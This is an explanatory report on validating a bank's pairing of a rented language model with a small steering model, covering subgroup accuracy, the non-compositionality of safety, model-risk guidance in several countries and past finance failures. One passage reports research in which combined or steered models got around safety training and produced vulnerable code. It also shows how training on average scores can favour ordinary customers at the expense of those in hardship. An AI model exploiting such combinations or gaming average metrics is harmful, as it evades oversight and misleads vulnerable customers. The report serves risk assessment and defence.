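Suppose the fictional bank extends its combination from the hardship team to all messages about loans. Ordinary cases, such as questions about a balance or a payment date, make up 90% of the traffic, and hardship cases the other 10%.

| Type of message | Share of messages | Base model alone, % correct | Combination, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 93 | 98 |
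| Hardship | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| All | 100% | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The averages are 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 90 = 92.7 for the base model and 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 for the combination. Wrong drafts fall from 73 to 58 per 1,000 messages, but those to customers in hardship rise from 10 to 40.

Reporting only the average would make this look like a 1.5-point improvement. Accuracy on hardship cases could fall as low as 45% before the combination's average dropped below the base model's. The average also weights all mistakes equally. A customer can easily query a wrong payment date, but one who wrongly believes that interest has stopped may accept a plan she can't afford.

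The separate approvals would not have caught the problem either, because nobody measured how often the base model turned good advice into a correct draft. The base model scored 90% on hardship cases by itself, and the specialists might have found the steering model's advice correct in 96% of them. For the combination to be right only 60% of the time, the base model must turn good advice into a correct draft at most 62.5% of the time (0.96 × 62.5% = 60%).

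Training can encourage this outcome. If the bank rewards the steering model for its average score, a 5-point gain on ordinary messages adds 4.5 points to the average, while a 30-point loss on hardship messages subtracts only 3.

The bank's figures are invented, but Koyluoglu found a milder version of the same pattern in the test on database queries. Accuracy rose by about 3 points overall. It rose by 5.19 points on simple questions and 0.93 on moderate ones, but fell by 4.21 on the most challenging. Fewer than one in ten of this benchmark's development questions are challenging, so the drop probably amounts to about four questions, too few to be sure that it is real.

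The individual answers that changed are firmer evidence. Advice turned 72 of the 1,074 answers from right to wrong. Since the overall gain was 33 answers, it must have turned about 105 from wrong to right. Most of the new errors came from the base model applying sensible advice where it didn't belong. In one case, it changed "CA" to "California", although the database used "CA". The base model had only 4 billion parameters, and a large commercial model may be better at recognising when advice doesn't apply.

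Koyluoglu's results on long expert documents were also uneven. The average gain was 4.9 points, but almost all of it came from two of the six tasks: security reviews, which improved by 20.4 points, and evaluations of tutoring, which improved by 9.0. Scores on two other tasks did not change, and scores on the last two got slightly worse. For all 18 clinical notes in the test, the steering model most often chose a strategy written for security reviews. The score on those notes fell by only 1.0 point, so bad advice does not always do much damage. But a bank would want to know that its steering model was treating one type of document as another, and the average gain would not show this.

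### What the safety theorem rules out

Some research makes the more general claim that no amount of checking the parts can guarantee that the whole is safe. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all of its parts do. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that safety is not compositional when an ability can depend on two others at once.

Spera's proof begins with a list of what a system can do and a set of rules about which abilities together produce others. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives every ability the system can reach. The system is safe if this final list contains nothing forbidden.

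The counterexample needs only three capabilities, A, B and F, where F is forbidden and the only rule is that A and B together produce F. A system with only A can reach nothing else, so it is safe, and the same is true of a system with only B. The combined system has both A and B, so it reaches F.

In the bank's case, A could be the steering model's ability to identify customers who are short of money from their account records. B could be the base model's ability to write a persuasive offer. F would be pressing expensive loans on people who can't afford them. Only the combination can do F, because the steering model can't write to customers and the base model can't tell which of them are struggling.

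The theorem depends on rules that require more than one ability. If every new ability followed from a single existing one, two safe systems would always be safe together, because anything they could reach together would already be within reach of one of them. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. Most such requirements are harmless, such as a travel assistant needing both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary.

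Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately simple and that researchers in logic and computer security have long known of similar effects. The counterexample disproves the claim that two safe parts always make a safe whole, but it does not show that any particular pair is unsafe. Within the same framework, a pair is unsafe only if its combined abilities include a set that leads to something forbidden, and many pairs have no such set. To check its own pair this way, the bank would need a complete list of the base model's abilities and the rules connecting them, which nobody has for a large language model.

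The theorem also doesn't cover the hardship example. In Spera's framework, adding a part never removes abilities, whereas the bank's problem is that advice made the base model worse at something it could already do. The evidence for that kind of failure comes from experiments such as Koyluoglu's.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an example closer to the bank's approval process, with a family of senders and a family of receivers. Sender 1 sends the number 1, sender 2 sends the number 2, and so on. Each receiver runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own number. Every sender and receiver is safe alone, but with ten of each, 10 of the 100 possible pairs are dangerous.

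No list of approved parts can separate the safe pairs from the dangerous ones. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so they must be on it too. The list then allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous. The bank could rule out the dangerous pairs by leaving all the receivers off the list, but it would also lose the 90 safe pairs.

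Franco and Gershenson also point out that a group of agents, examined as a whole, is a bigger agent. The bank can likewise treat its two models as one system by approving together a named steering model, a named base model, and the template and settings that join them.

In experiments, combined models have got around safeguards. Franco and Gershenson cite work by Jones and colleagues in which language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials when combined and in 3% when used alone. Steering can also weaken a base model's safety training even when standard checks look good. Goyal and Daumé found this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) when they altered the internal activations of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

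### The case for steering over fine-tuning

These problems don't make steering harder to validate than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the large model's weights, which can damage abilities unrelated to the new task, and nobody can read the changed weights to find out what went wrong. A steering model leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so if its advice causes trouble, the bank can switch off the steering model and go back to the base model it tested earlier, provided the vendor hasn't changed that model since.

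Asawa and colleagues argue that this makes their method robust. Besides the maths check on GPT-4o mini, they took a steering model trained only to advise on review length and paired it with a newer base model from the GPT-5 family. They found no loss of performance in maths, translation from Kalamang or a programming test.

This is good evidence that a strong base model can ignore irrelevant advice. It is less informative about the hardship cases, where the advice is on the right subject and the base model has good reason to follow it. A model solving a maths problem can easily disregard a tip about the length of a review, but "HP3" looks important in a message about a payment plan.

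Readable advice also helps explain failures, whereas fine-tuning leaves no written advice to examine. Koyluoglu had a language model examine the 72 database answers that the advice had spoiled. In about two thirds of them, the steering model had chosen the default strategy, which adds no text, so the harm in those cases came from the specific directives. Four of the 63 directives did more harm than good overall. A bank could reword or remove those four and test again.

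However, readable advice does not always accurately show what information the steering model had. In the bookshelf example, the ExecTune model's advice mentions what "the gold solution" uses, although the model was not given a solution. It probably learned the phrase in training, because the stronger model that wrote its examples was given the correct solutions. A bank's steering model could similarly refer to a policy or an earlier decision that it was never given, and a busy reviewer might assume from the reference that someone had checked.

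## What financial supervisors expect of bought and customised models

Long before banks rented language models, they bought credit scores and pricing software whose workings they could not inspect, and supervisors had to decide how much a buyer should know about such products. The most detailed US guidance on this dates from 2011. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced it with a shorter text that leaves out generative AI. The 2011 text is still the better checklist for a bank that rents its base model.

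### What the 2011 guidance asked of a vendor model

The Federal Reserve circulated the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. The guidance applies the same principles to bought models as to those built in-house, though the process may differ somewhat.

The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require "developmental evidence" from the vendor explaining the product's components, design and intended use. The vendor should also supply test results and state where using the product may cause problems. The bank should find out what data the vendor used to develop the model and how well it represents the bank's own situation. For the payment letters, the bank would ask whether the base model was trained on letters to borrowers in difficulty, and which country's lending rules those letters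 were written under.

The bank still has to validate its own use of the product, whatever the vendor supplies. Because a vendor may withhold its code, the supervisors accepted that a bank might rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which don't require access to the code. In sensitivity analysis, validators make small changes to the inputs and check whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. In benchmarking, they compare the output with another model's output or with other data. The bank should also keep monitoring how well the vendor's model performs, using the bank's own outcomes.

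Under the guidance, banks were also expected to document and justify any customisation. A steering model is a much bigger customisation than choosing a setting. The fictional bank would have to explain why a trained advisor is better than a fixed prompt, and why the template gives the advice priority over the account record.

Finally, the supervisors wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have contingency plans in case the model became unavailable or the vendor could no longer support it. A rented language model will almost certainly become unavailable at some point. With 60 days' notice of retirement, the fictional bank has little time to choose another base model, retrain the steering model if necessary and test the new combination.

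Two provisions outside the vendor section also fit combinations of models. Under the first, developers should evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. Under the second, if a variation of a model needs its own validation, the bank should list it separately in its model inventory, with a cross-reference to the other versions. By that rule, one steering model paired with two base models would need two entries.

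### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It is 12 pages long, compared with 18 for the FDIC's version of the old text.

The definition of a model is now narrower, covering only complex quantitative methods and systems that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates, such as the chance of a missed payment. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies explicitly exclude simple arithmetic, such as halving a $420 payment, and rule-based software that uses no such theory.

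The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC's 2017 version set the threshold at $1 billion for banks the FDIC supervised, with a similar exception.

Validation keeps the three components it had in 2011:

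| Component | What validators do | How it could apply to the payment letters |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assess the design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests | Check whether the steering model's training rewarded correct statements about interest |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare outputs with what happened | Compare the plan described in each letter with the plan the customer received |
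| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether the model still performs as expected when conditions change | Grade a sample of new drafts every week |

Conceptual soundness is the hardest of these to assess for a rented model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow some flexibility, noting that benchmarking or interpretability measures may be more practical than examining a model's theory. They list changes in products, customers, data and markets as reasons to reassess a model during monitoring. They do not list a vendor's change to the model itself, although in the section on vendors they do ask banks to check that bought models remain reliable.

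The agencies also stopped expecting banks to review each model at least once a year. Timing now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. A yearly review would be too infrequent for a combination, since either model can change several times a year.

#### The new vendor section

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". A comparison of the two texts shows what the agencies removed:

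| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the vendor | Require evidence of how the vendor developed the model, test results and stated limitations | Develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance |
| The bank's own checks | Validate the bank's use, relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if the code is hidden | Validate the product, using internal or outside reviewers |
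| Customisation | Document and justify | Document, justify and evaluate |
| Loss of the vendor | Keep knowledge in-house and have contingency plans | No equivalent |

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology, and say that the principles of model risk management still apply. But they no longer tell banks to demand particular documents. The change is more realistic for a bank renting a general-purpose language model, because one customer has little power to make the vendor disclose its training data. It also gives the bank's purchasing team less supervisory guidance to cite when it asks the vendor for information.

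The requirement to evaluate customisation is an improvement because it makes a bank find out whether a steering model's advice makes the replies better. A bank can justify the model on paper by arguing that hardship cases need specialist advice.

Dropping the contingency plan is the more serious loss because vendors often retire language models. Banks may still have to plan for a vendor's exit under separate guidance on third-party relationships, which the agencies are also rewriting. The agencies have extended the comment period on that proposal to 16 December 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026; Newsroom America, 2026).

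#### Risk from models that interact

Both texts tell banks to assess model risk for each model and in aggregate. Aggregate risk comes from interactions and dependencies among models, from shared assumptions, data or methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once.

Suppose the fictional bank uses the same base model for five tasks, each with a 2% chance of failing badly in any quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five tasks fail in the same quarter is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If the tasks fail only when a change to the shared base model breaks all five, the chance is 2%. Five separate validation reports, each recording a 2% risk, would look the same in both cases.

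This part of the guidance comes closest to addressing the problem that two models can each be sound but work badly together, but neither text gives a method for measuring the interactions. Supervisors also wrote about aggregate risk across all of a bank's models, so a bank could meet the expectation with a summary for its board and never test a particular pair together.

### Is a steering model an overlay?

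Suppose a bank's model forecasts $10 million in loan losses, but the bank's credit team thinks the model's data cover too few recessions and raises the figure to $11.5 million. The extra $1.5 million is an overlay, an in-house adjustment to a model's output.

Supervisors accept overlays but don't want them to substitute for a better model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC called conservative adjustments an effective tool, "though not an excuse to avoid improving models". They warned that an adjustment that looks conservative may not be, and told banks to support claims of conservatism with a definition and a measurement. In 2026 the agencies listed overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model stops performing as expected. They added that a bank's monitoring of a vendor model can provide the evidence for an overlay.

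Some kinds of steering fit this description better than others. A small model that rewrites finished drafts is an overlay in the ordinary sense. Token-level steering is similar, because it adds a number to each of the base model's scores. Text steering is closer to customisation, since the advice reaches the base model before it writes anything.

When supervisors set expectations for overlays, they assume that somebody can eventually repair the underlying model. The fictional bank cannot repair the base model, so any steering model that compensates for its weaknesses will stay in place for as long as the bank uses the base model. However the bank classifies the steering model, it therefore needs its own full validation rather than a short note explaining a temporary correction.

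The 2011 guidance also covers overrides, where a user ignores, changes or reverses a model's output. Banks should record the reasons for overrides and track whether they turned out well. If users override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

At the fictional bank, an employee who corrects a draft is overriding the combination. The bank can group the corrections by cause and use them to improve the template or retrain the steering model. But a low override rate is reassuring only if employees notice the errors. If testing finds 58 wrong drafts per 1,000 and employees correct only 20, at least 38 wrong letters per 1,000 are reaching customers, and the low override rate is a sign of poor checking.

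### What the exclusion of generative AI leaves in place

In the third footnote of SR 26-2, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool or system the guidance doesn't cover. The principles still apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

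For a letter-writing system, the practical change from 2011 is smaller than it looks, because the 2011 definition didn't cover letters either. In a footnote to that definition, though, supervisors asked banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to more qualitative methods. The 2026 footnote is vaguer about how strict the controls should be.

Even for models within its scope, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. If the fictional bank's letters repeatedly and wrongly told customers that interest stops, the bank could not defend itself on the grounds that SR 26-2 excludes the model that wrote them.

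FINOS, a foundation that supports open-source software in finance, makes a similar argument about generative systems used in loan decisions. It notes that fair-lending law, credit-reporting rules and expectations for third-party risk still apply, but argues that banks no longer have a single framework under which they can defend a model. A compliance team now has to work out which rules apply to each part of the system.

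In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of AI and generative AI in particular. A request for information asks the public for evidence and views, and does not set policy. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

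#### The OCC's framework for examiners

Supervisors did not wait for the request before asking banks about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun to do so during routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary systems such as customer service tools.

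The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so it is the closest thing the fictional bank has to US model guidance. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Reading it would still be sensible, because a bank's examiners may be using it.

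Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. The fictional bank's combination falls between the two. It cannot send a letter or change a loan, but its drafts go to customers who may rely on them, and a mistake could lead a customer to accept a plan she can't afford.

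*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the details, several of which suit a combination well. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change, and consider the system's dependence on other systems. It may adapt model risk principles to systems that give varying answers or rely on models that a third party continuously updates. It may also set the amount of human review according to the volume of work, which matters if one employee must approve hundreds of drafts a day.

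The framework also says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Examiners may therefore ask the fictional bank for its accuracy on hardship cases as well as its overall accuracy.

### Can the steering model be in scope when the base model is not?

Suppose the fictional bank replaces its advisor with a small classifier that reads each message, estimates the probability that the customer is in hardship, and sends likely cases to a base model with a special template. Only the base model generates text. There are two ways to apply SR 26-2 to this arrangement.

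One reading treats each model separately. The classifier uses statistical methods to turn data into a quantitative estimate, so it meets the definition if it is complex enough. The footnote says the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and makes no exception for those that feed a generative one. On this reading, the classifier is in scope and the base model is not.

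The other is to look at the whole system. The definition refers to a "method, system, or approach", and this system produces letters, which are not quantitative estimates. The classifier's only purpose is to help produce the letters. On this reading, the combination is a generative system and falls entirely outside the guidance.

The two readings give different results for different kinds of steering:

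| Small model | Its output | Looking at each model | Looking at the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that routes messages | A probability | In scope | Out of scope |
| Non-generative selector that scores drafts | A score for each draft | In scope | Out of scope |
| Language model that fills in a fixed form | Values from a list | Unclear | Out of scope |
| Language model that adjusts token scores | Numbers | Unclear, probably out | Out of scope |
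| Language model that writes advice | Text | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The fictional bank's original steering model belongs in the last row. It is small and the bank built it, but it is a generative model, so SR 26-2 excludes it on either reading. The form-filling advisor is harder to place because it is a language model used as a classifier.

Looking at each model separately fits the text better. Under the whole-system reading, a bank could take a credit-scoring model out of scope just by attaching a text generator that explains the scores, and the agencies can hardly have intended that. The case for keeping the classifier in scope is even stronger if the bank also uses its estimate elsewhere, for example to decide whom to call about late payments.

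But winning that argument may not achieve much. SR 26-2 counts only financial harm, and a bank judges a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. If hardship cases are a small share of lending, the bank could decide that the classifier is immaterial, and would then need to do little more than list and monitor it. Even a thorough validation of the classifier would show only that it identifies hardship cases correctly, not whether the letters those customers receive are right.

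The OCC's November framework has the same dividing line, because it refers examiners to the April guidance for non-generative models. An examiner could therefore use one document for the classifier and another for the base model. The bank can avoid this problem by validating the combination as one system and then noting which parts SR 26-2 covers.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries' supervisors have not copied the US exclusion, and CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent.

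| Text | Status | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Issued 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | In force since May 2024, amended April 2026 | Firms with approval to use internal models for capital requirements | No exclusion |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Final text September 2025, effective 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Included |
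| Singapore, AI risk management guidelines | Consultation text November 2025 | Financial institutions | Included |

#### The UK

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023). They apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, which excludes many smaller banks. The PRA's definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so a letter-writing system can qualify.

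The PRA expects more of firms that use vendor models than the US agencies do. It expects a firm to satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the firm's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the model. The fictional bank would find the first step very difficult, because it would need to see the vendor's validation work.

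The PRA groups overlays and overrides as "post-model adjustments". It expects a consistent process for them across the firm, with documentation, independent review in proportion to their importance, and triggers for fixing the underlying problem. It also expects an inventory that helps the firm identify how its models depend on each other. An inventory can record that the steering model feeds the base model, but validators would still have to test the effect on the base model.

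The 2026 version changes little for AI. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified in April that firms need not meet the SS1/23 expectations to have an internal model approved. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the PRA has issued no new AI-specific rules. The PRA has instead discussed how the existing principles apply, including with 21 firms at two meetings in October 2025. According to Financial Institutions News, the PRA and the Bank of England say they wrote the principles with AI in mind and intend to build on them in 2026.

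#### Canada and Singapore

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, defines a model in its guideline E-23 as something that processes data to generate "results", and explicitly includes AI methods. A draft letter is a result, so there is little room to argue that the steering model is in scope but the base model is not. The guideline covers both third-party and in-house models. It also applies to insurers, which SR 26-2 does not address. Canadian institutions have until 1 May 2027 to prepare.

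The Monetary Authority of Singapore chose to write about AI separately from model risk. In its consultation text, which covers generative AI and AI agents, including third-party AI, it asks institutions to judge each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. It proposed a 12-month transition period after the final guidelines are issued. Because the proposed assessment starts from the use of AI, a bank would naturally assess the payment letters as one use that includes both models.

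The Canadian and Singaporean starting points suit a combination of models better than the American one. A bank operating in several countries could validate the whole combination once, to the strictest of these standards, and would then have most of what a US examiner might ask for.

### When the vendor discloses neither data nor method

A bank in this position can meet some of these expectations fully, some partly and others not at all. It can fully document its customisation, because it owns the steering model, the training examples and the template. It can monitor the replies and compare them with its own records. It can also prepare for the vendor's exit by keeping its test messages and approved answers in a form that works with any base model.

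Validators can do sensitivity analysis without the vendor's help. They can change the payment from $420 to $425, reword the customer's message or remove one line of advice, and check whether the draft changes as it should. The 2011 guidance also recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions. At the fictional bank, the draft might still be correct with either a confusing code in the advice or a missing entry in the account record, but go wrong when both occur together. Validators can also benchmark the draft against one from a second vendor's model or a letter assembled by ordinary software.

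The bank can only partly meet the expectation to understand the vendor's development data. It cannot find out whether the base model learned from enough examples of borrowers in difficulty, but it can test the two models together on messages from each group of customers it serves. These tests cover only the groups and problems the bank thinks to include, so they cannot fully replace knowledge of the training data, which would also have pointed validators to weaknesses they hadn't thought of.

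The bank cannot assess the base model's conceptual soundness in the traditional sense, because that would require evidence about how the vendor designed and trained it. The PRA also expects the bank to confirm that the vendor's own validation met the bank's standards, and the bank cannot do that either. Testing can show that the base model handled 500 hardship messages well, but not why, so the bank has less reason to trust it with a new kind of message.

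The 2011 guidance said that a bank unable to carry out necessary validation before using a model should document that, tell users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. It also said that if validation finds serious deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or allow it only under tight limits until they are resolved. For the payment letters, the bank could have software insert the sentence about interest, restrict the combination to customers with a single personal loan, and require an employee to check every draft against the account record. A bank that wanted to send the letters without that check would need much stronger evidence from its own tests, because it would still lack the vendor's documents.

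## Where model risk practice has failed in finance

Large financial firms with formal controls over their models have still lost money or harmed customers because of those models. In some cases nobody had created the check that would have caught the problem, and in others staff skipped a check that existed. In others still, the check worked but people with more influence overruled the validators. The fictional bank has to plan for all three kinds of failure, because a new rule helps only where one was missing.

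### JPMorgan's new risk measure

In early 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the biggest positions the "London Whale". The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst days. At the 95% level JPMorgan used, a VaR of $67 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on one trading day in 20.

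In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. That same month JPMorgan approved a new VaR model, which produced a much lower risk estimate for the same portfolio and brought the office back under the limit. In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reported that the bank revised the figure in May to $129 million, nearly double the original.

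Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes JPMorgan's own report on the affair. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. One spreadsheet also contained a mistake. The modeller had intended to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided by their sum:

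intended result = (new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates

actual result = (new rate − old rate) / sum of the two rates

The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula should have given 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but it gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%. VaR depends on how much rates and prices move, so halving the changes lowered VaR. The formula may not explain the whole gap between $67 million and $129 million, because JPMorgan got the higher figure by going back to its old model, which differed in other ways too.

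JPMorgan required a separate model review group to approve the new model. The reviewers noticed the manual spreadsheets but approved the model without finding the formula error. On 23 January, shortly before the approval, a trader emailed the modeller to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The modeller reported to that trader, so the person building the risk measure worked for the business whose risk it measured.

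The portfolio lost about $6 billion, and JPMorgan paid roughly another $1 billion in penalties to US and British regulators. The trades caused the losses, but the new VaR model removed a limit breach that should have made the office cut its positions. Even the corrected VaR would not have shown how much was at stake, because it describes a single day and these losses built up over months. The final loss was about 46 times the corrected figure.

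At the fictional bank, a similar mistake could occur in the software that scores the test's draft replies. Suppose two people grade each of 1,000 drafts and agree that 58 are wrong. If the software divides 58 by the 2,000 grades instead of the 1,000 drafts, it reports an error rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 5.8%. If the bank's limit is 4%, it would then approve a combination it should have rejected. The hardship team has little reason to question a low error rate, and validators facing a launch date may not question it either.

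### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) also got around a risk limit by changing how it measured the risk. Its customers could withdraw their deposits at short notice, but it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure, SVB had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its model's assumption about how long deposits would stay, instead of reducing the risk.

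Low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, provided customers leave them there. The longer the model assumes the deposits will stay, the more of the bank's bond losses they appear to offset.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and bonds and $90 billion of deposits, which leaves $10 billion of equity (what the bank would have left after paying everyone it owes). Its loans and bonds have a duration of four years, meaning that they lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. The bank tests a rise of two points under two assumptions about its deposits:

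| | Deposit duration of 2 years | Deposit duration of 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on loans and bonds | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Offsetting gain on deposits | $3.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Fall in equity | $4.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Fall as a share of equity | 44% | 17% |

If the bank's limit is a 25% fall, the new assumption ends the breach, although the bank's bonds and deposits have not changed.

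SVB assumed that its deposits would stay longer. The Federal Reserve called its assumptions "counterintuitive", since rising rates tempt customers to move their money to accounts that pay more. Over the same period, SVB also removed hedges meant to protect it against rising rates.

The limit had worked as a check, repeatedly showing that the bank was taking more risk than its policy allowed, but SVB's managers changed the calculation while keeping the limit. Supervisors also had the information, since a report for the last quarter of 2021 had already recorded a breach of SVB's limits on how much of its economic value was at risk.

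On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it was selling bonds and wanted to raise capital. The Federal Reserve found that depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and that management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, and the FDIC first estimated the cost to its deposit insurance fund at about $20 billion. The changed assumption had removed a reason to reduce the risk 11 months before the failure, when the bank still had time to act. It did not start the run, however, and SVB had other serious weaknesses, including failed liquidity tests.

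The fictional bank could do something similar with its grading rules. Suppose it requires 90% accuracy on hardship messages, and the combination gets 120 of 200 test messages right, or 60%. In 64 of the 80 wrong drafts, the only fault is a missing sentence about interest. The hardship team argues that this sentence should be optional because customers can read about interest on the bank's website. With that change, 184 drafts count as correct and accuracy rises to 92%, even though customers would receive the same letters.

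A bank sometimes has good reason to change its grading rules, for instance when the law changes what a letter must include. But a change proposed while the combination is failing needs more scrutiny than usual, and validators should report scores under both the old and new rules.

### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

JPMorgan and SVB both had a relevant check. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using computer models, lacked one for years, although its employees knew it was missing.

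Two Sigma stored some of its models' parameters, the numbers that control how a model behaves, in a database separate from the code. Staff could change them there without approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023.

Two Sigma had warnings in between. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* quotes a senior engineer who wrote in January 2022 that it was "dangerous to allow this". In June 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. The firm reversed the changes before the market opened, allowed only certain engineers access and required written requests for future changes.

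Even so, one modeller changed parameters in 14 live models between November 2021 and August 2023, and about two thirds of that period came after the new restrictions were introduced. A written request leaves a record, but it prevents a bad change only if the recipient can judge the change and is allowed to refuse it.

A modeller at Two Sigma altered "decorrelation" parameters, which were meant to keep a model from repeating the forecasts of other models. The law firm Carlton Fields reports in *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* that the changes cost some clients about $165 million and gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge under whistleblower rules. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

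Clients as a group came out at least $235 million ahead, so a report on average performance would have made the unauthorised changes look like an improvement. But some clients lost money, and they were still entitled to the strategy they had paid for.

A steered system has many such numbers and texts outside the models themselves. In token-level steering, as the earlier example showed, changing the strength setting can reverse the usual recommendation. The template is just as sensitive. If a data scientist changes "follow the account record" to "follow the advice", the base model may start repeating mistakes it used to correct, and a file comparison would show no change in either model's weights.

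Incentives could make this worse. A data scientist whose bonus depends on the combined system's average score might, in good faith, make many small changes that each slightly help ordinary customers but harm those in hardship. The bank should therefore not give the people who build the steering model direct access to the live settings.

### Equifax's wrong dates

Equifax sells credit scores to lenders, so this case also shows the problem from the buyer's side. The error was in the software that prepared the data. The lenders had bought a familiar product, and the mathematics of the scores had not changed.

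According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, Equifax put "test code" into live use when it changed the code on its scoring server on 17 March 2022. Some of the facts used for scoring depend on the date, such as whether a customer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The server began to calculate these facts from a fixed date instead of the current one. It then passed them to scoring models such as FICO's, which applied their usual formulas to the wrong information.

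The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax calculated that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of those scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have got worse credit terms. Equifax also sold some of the incorrect data directly, so scores that other companies calculated from it may have been wrong too.

Equifax discovered the problem in March but did not notify the affected lenders and insurers until the summer, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024). These companies therefore went at least seven more weeks without knowing they had decisions to revisit. A lender would have struggled to notice the error on its own, because if 5% of its applicants had scores 25 points too low, its average score would have fallen by only 1.25 points on a scale of 300 to 850.

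The direct costs have grown slowly:

| Who | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $485,000 | The scoring error |
| New York | $725,000 | The scoring error, which lowered the scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers |
| CFPB | $15 million | The scoring error and failures in handling consumers' disputes |
| Class action | $100 million, proposed | About 4 million people whose scores Equifax misreported |

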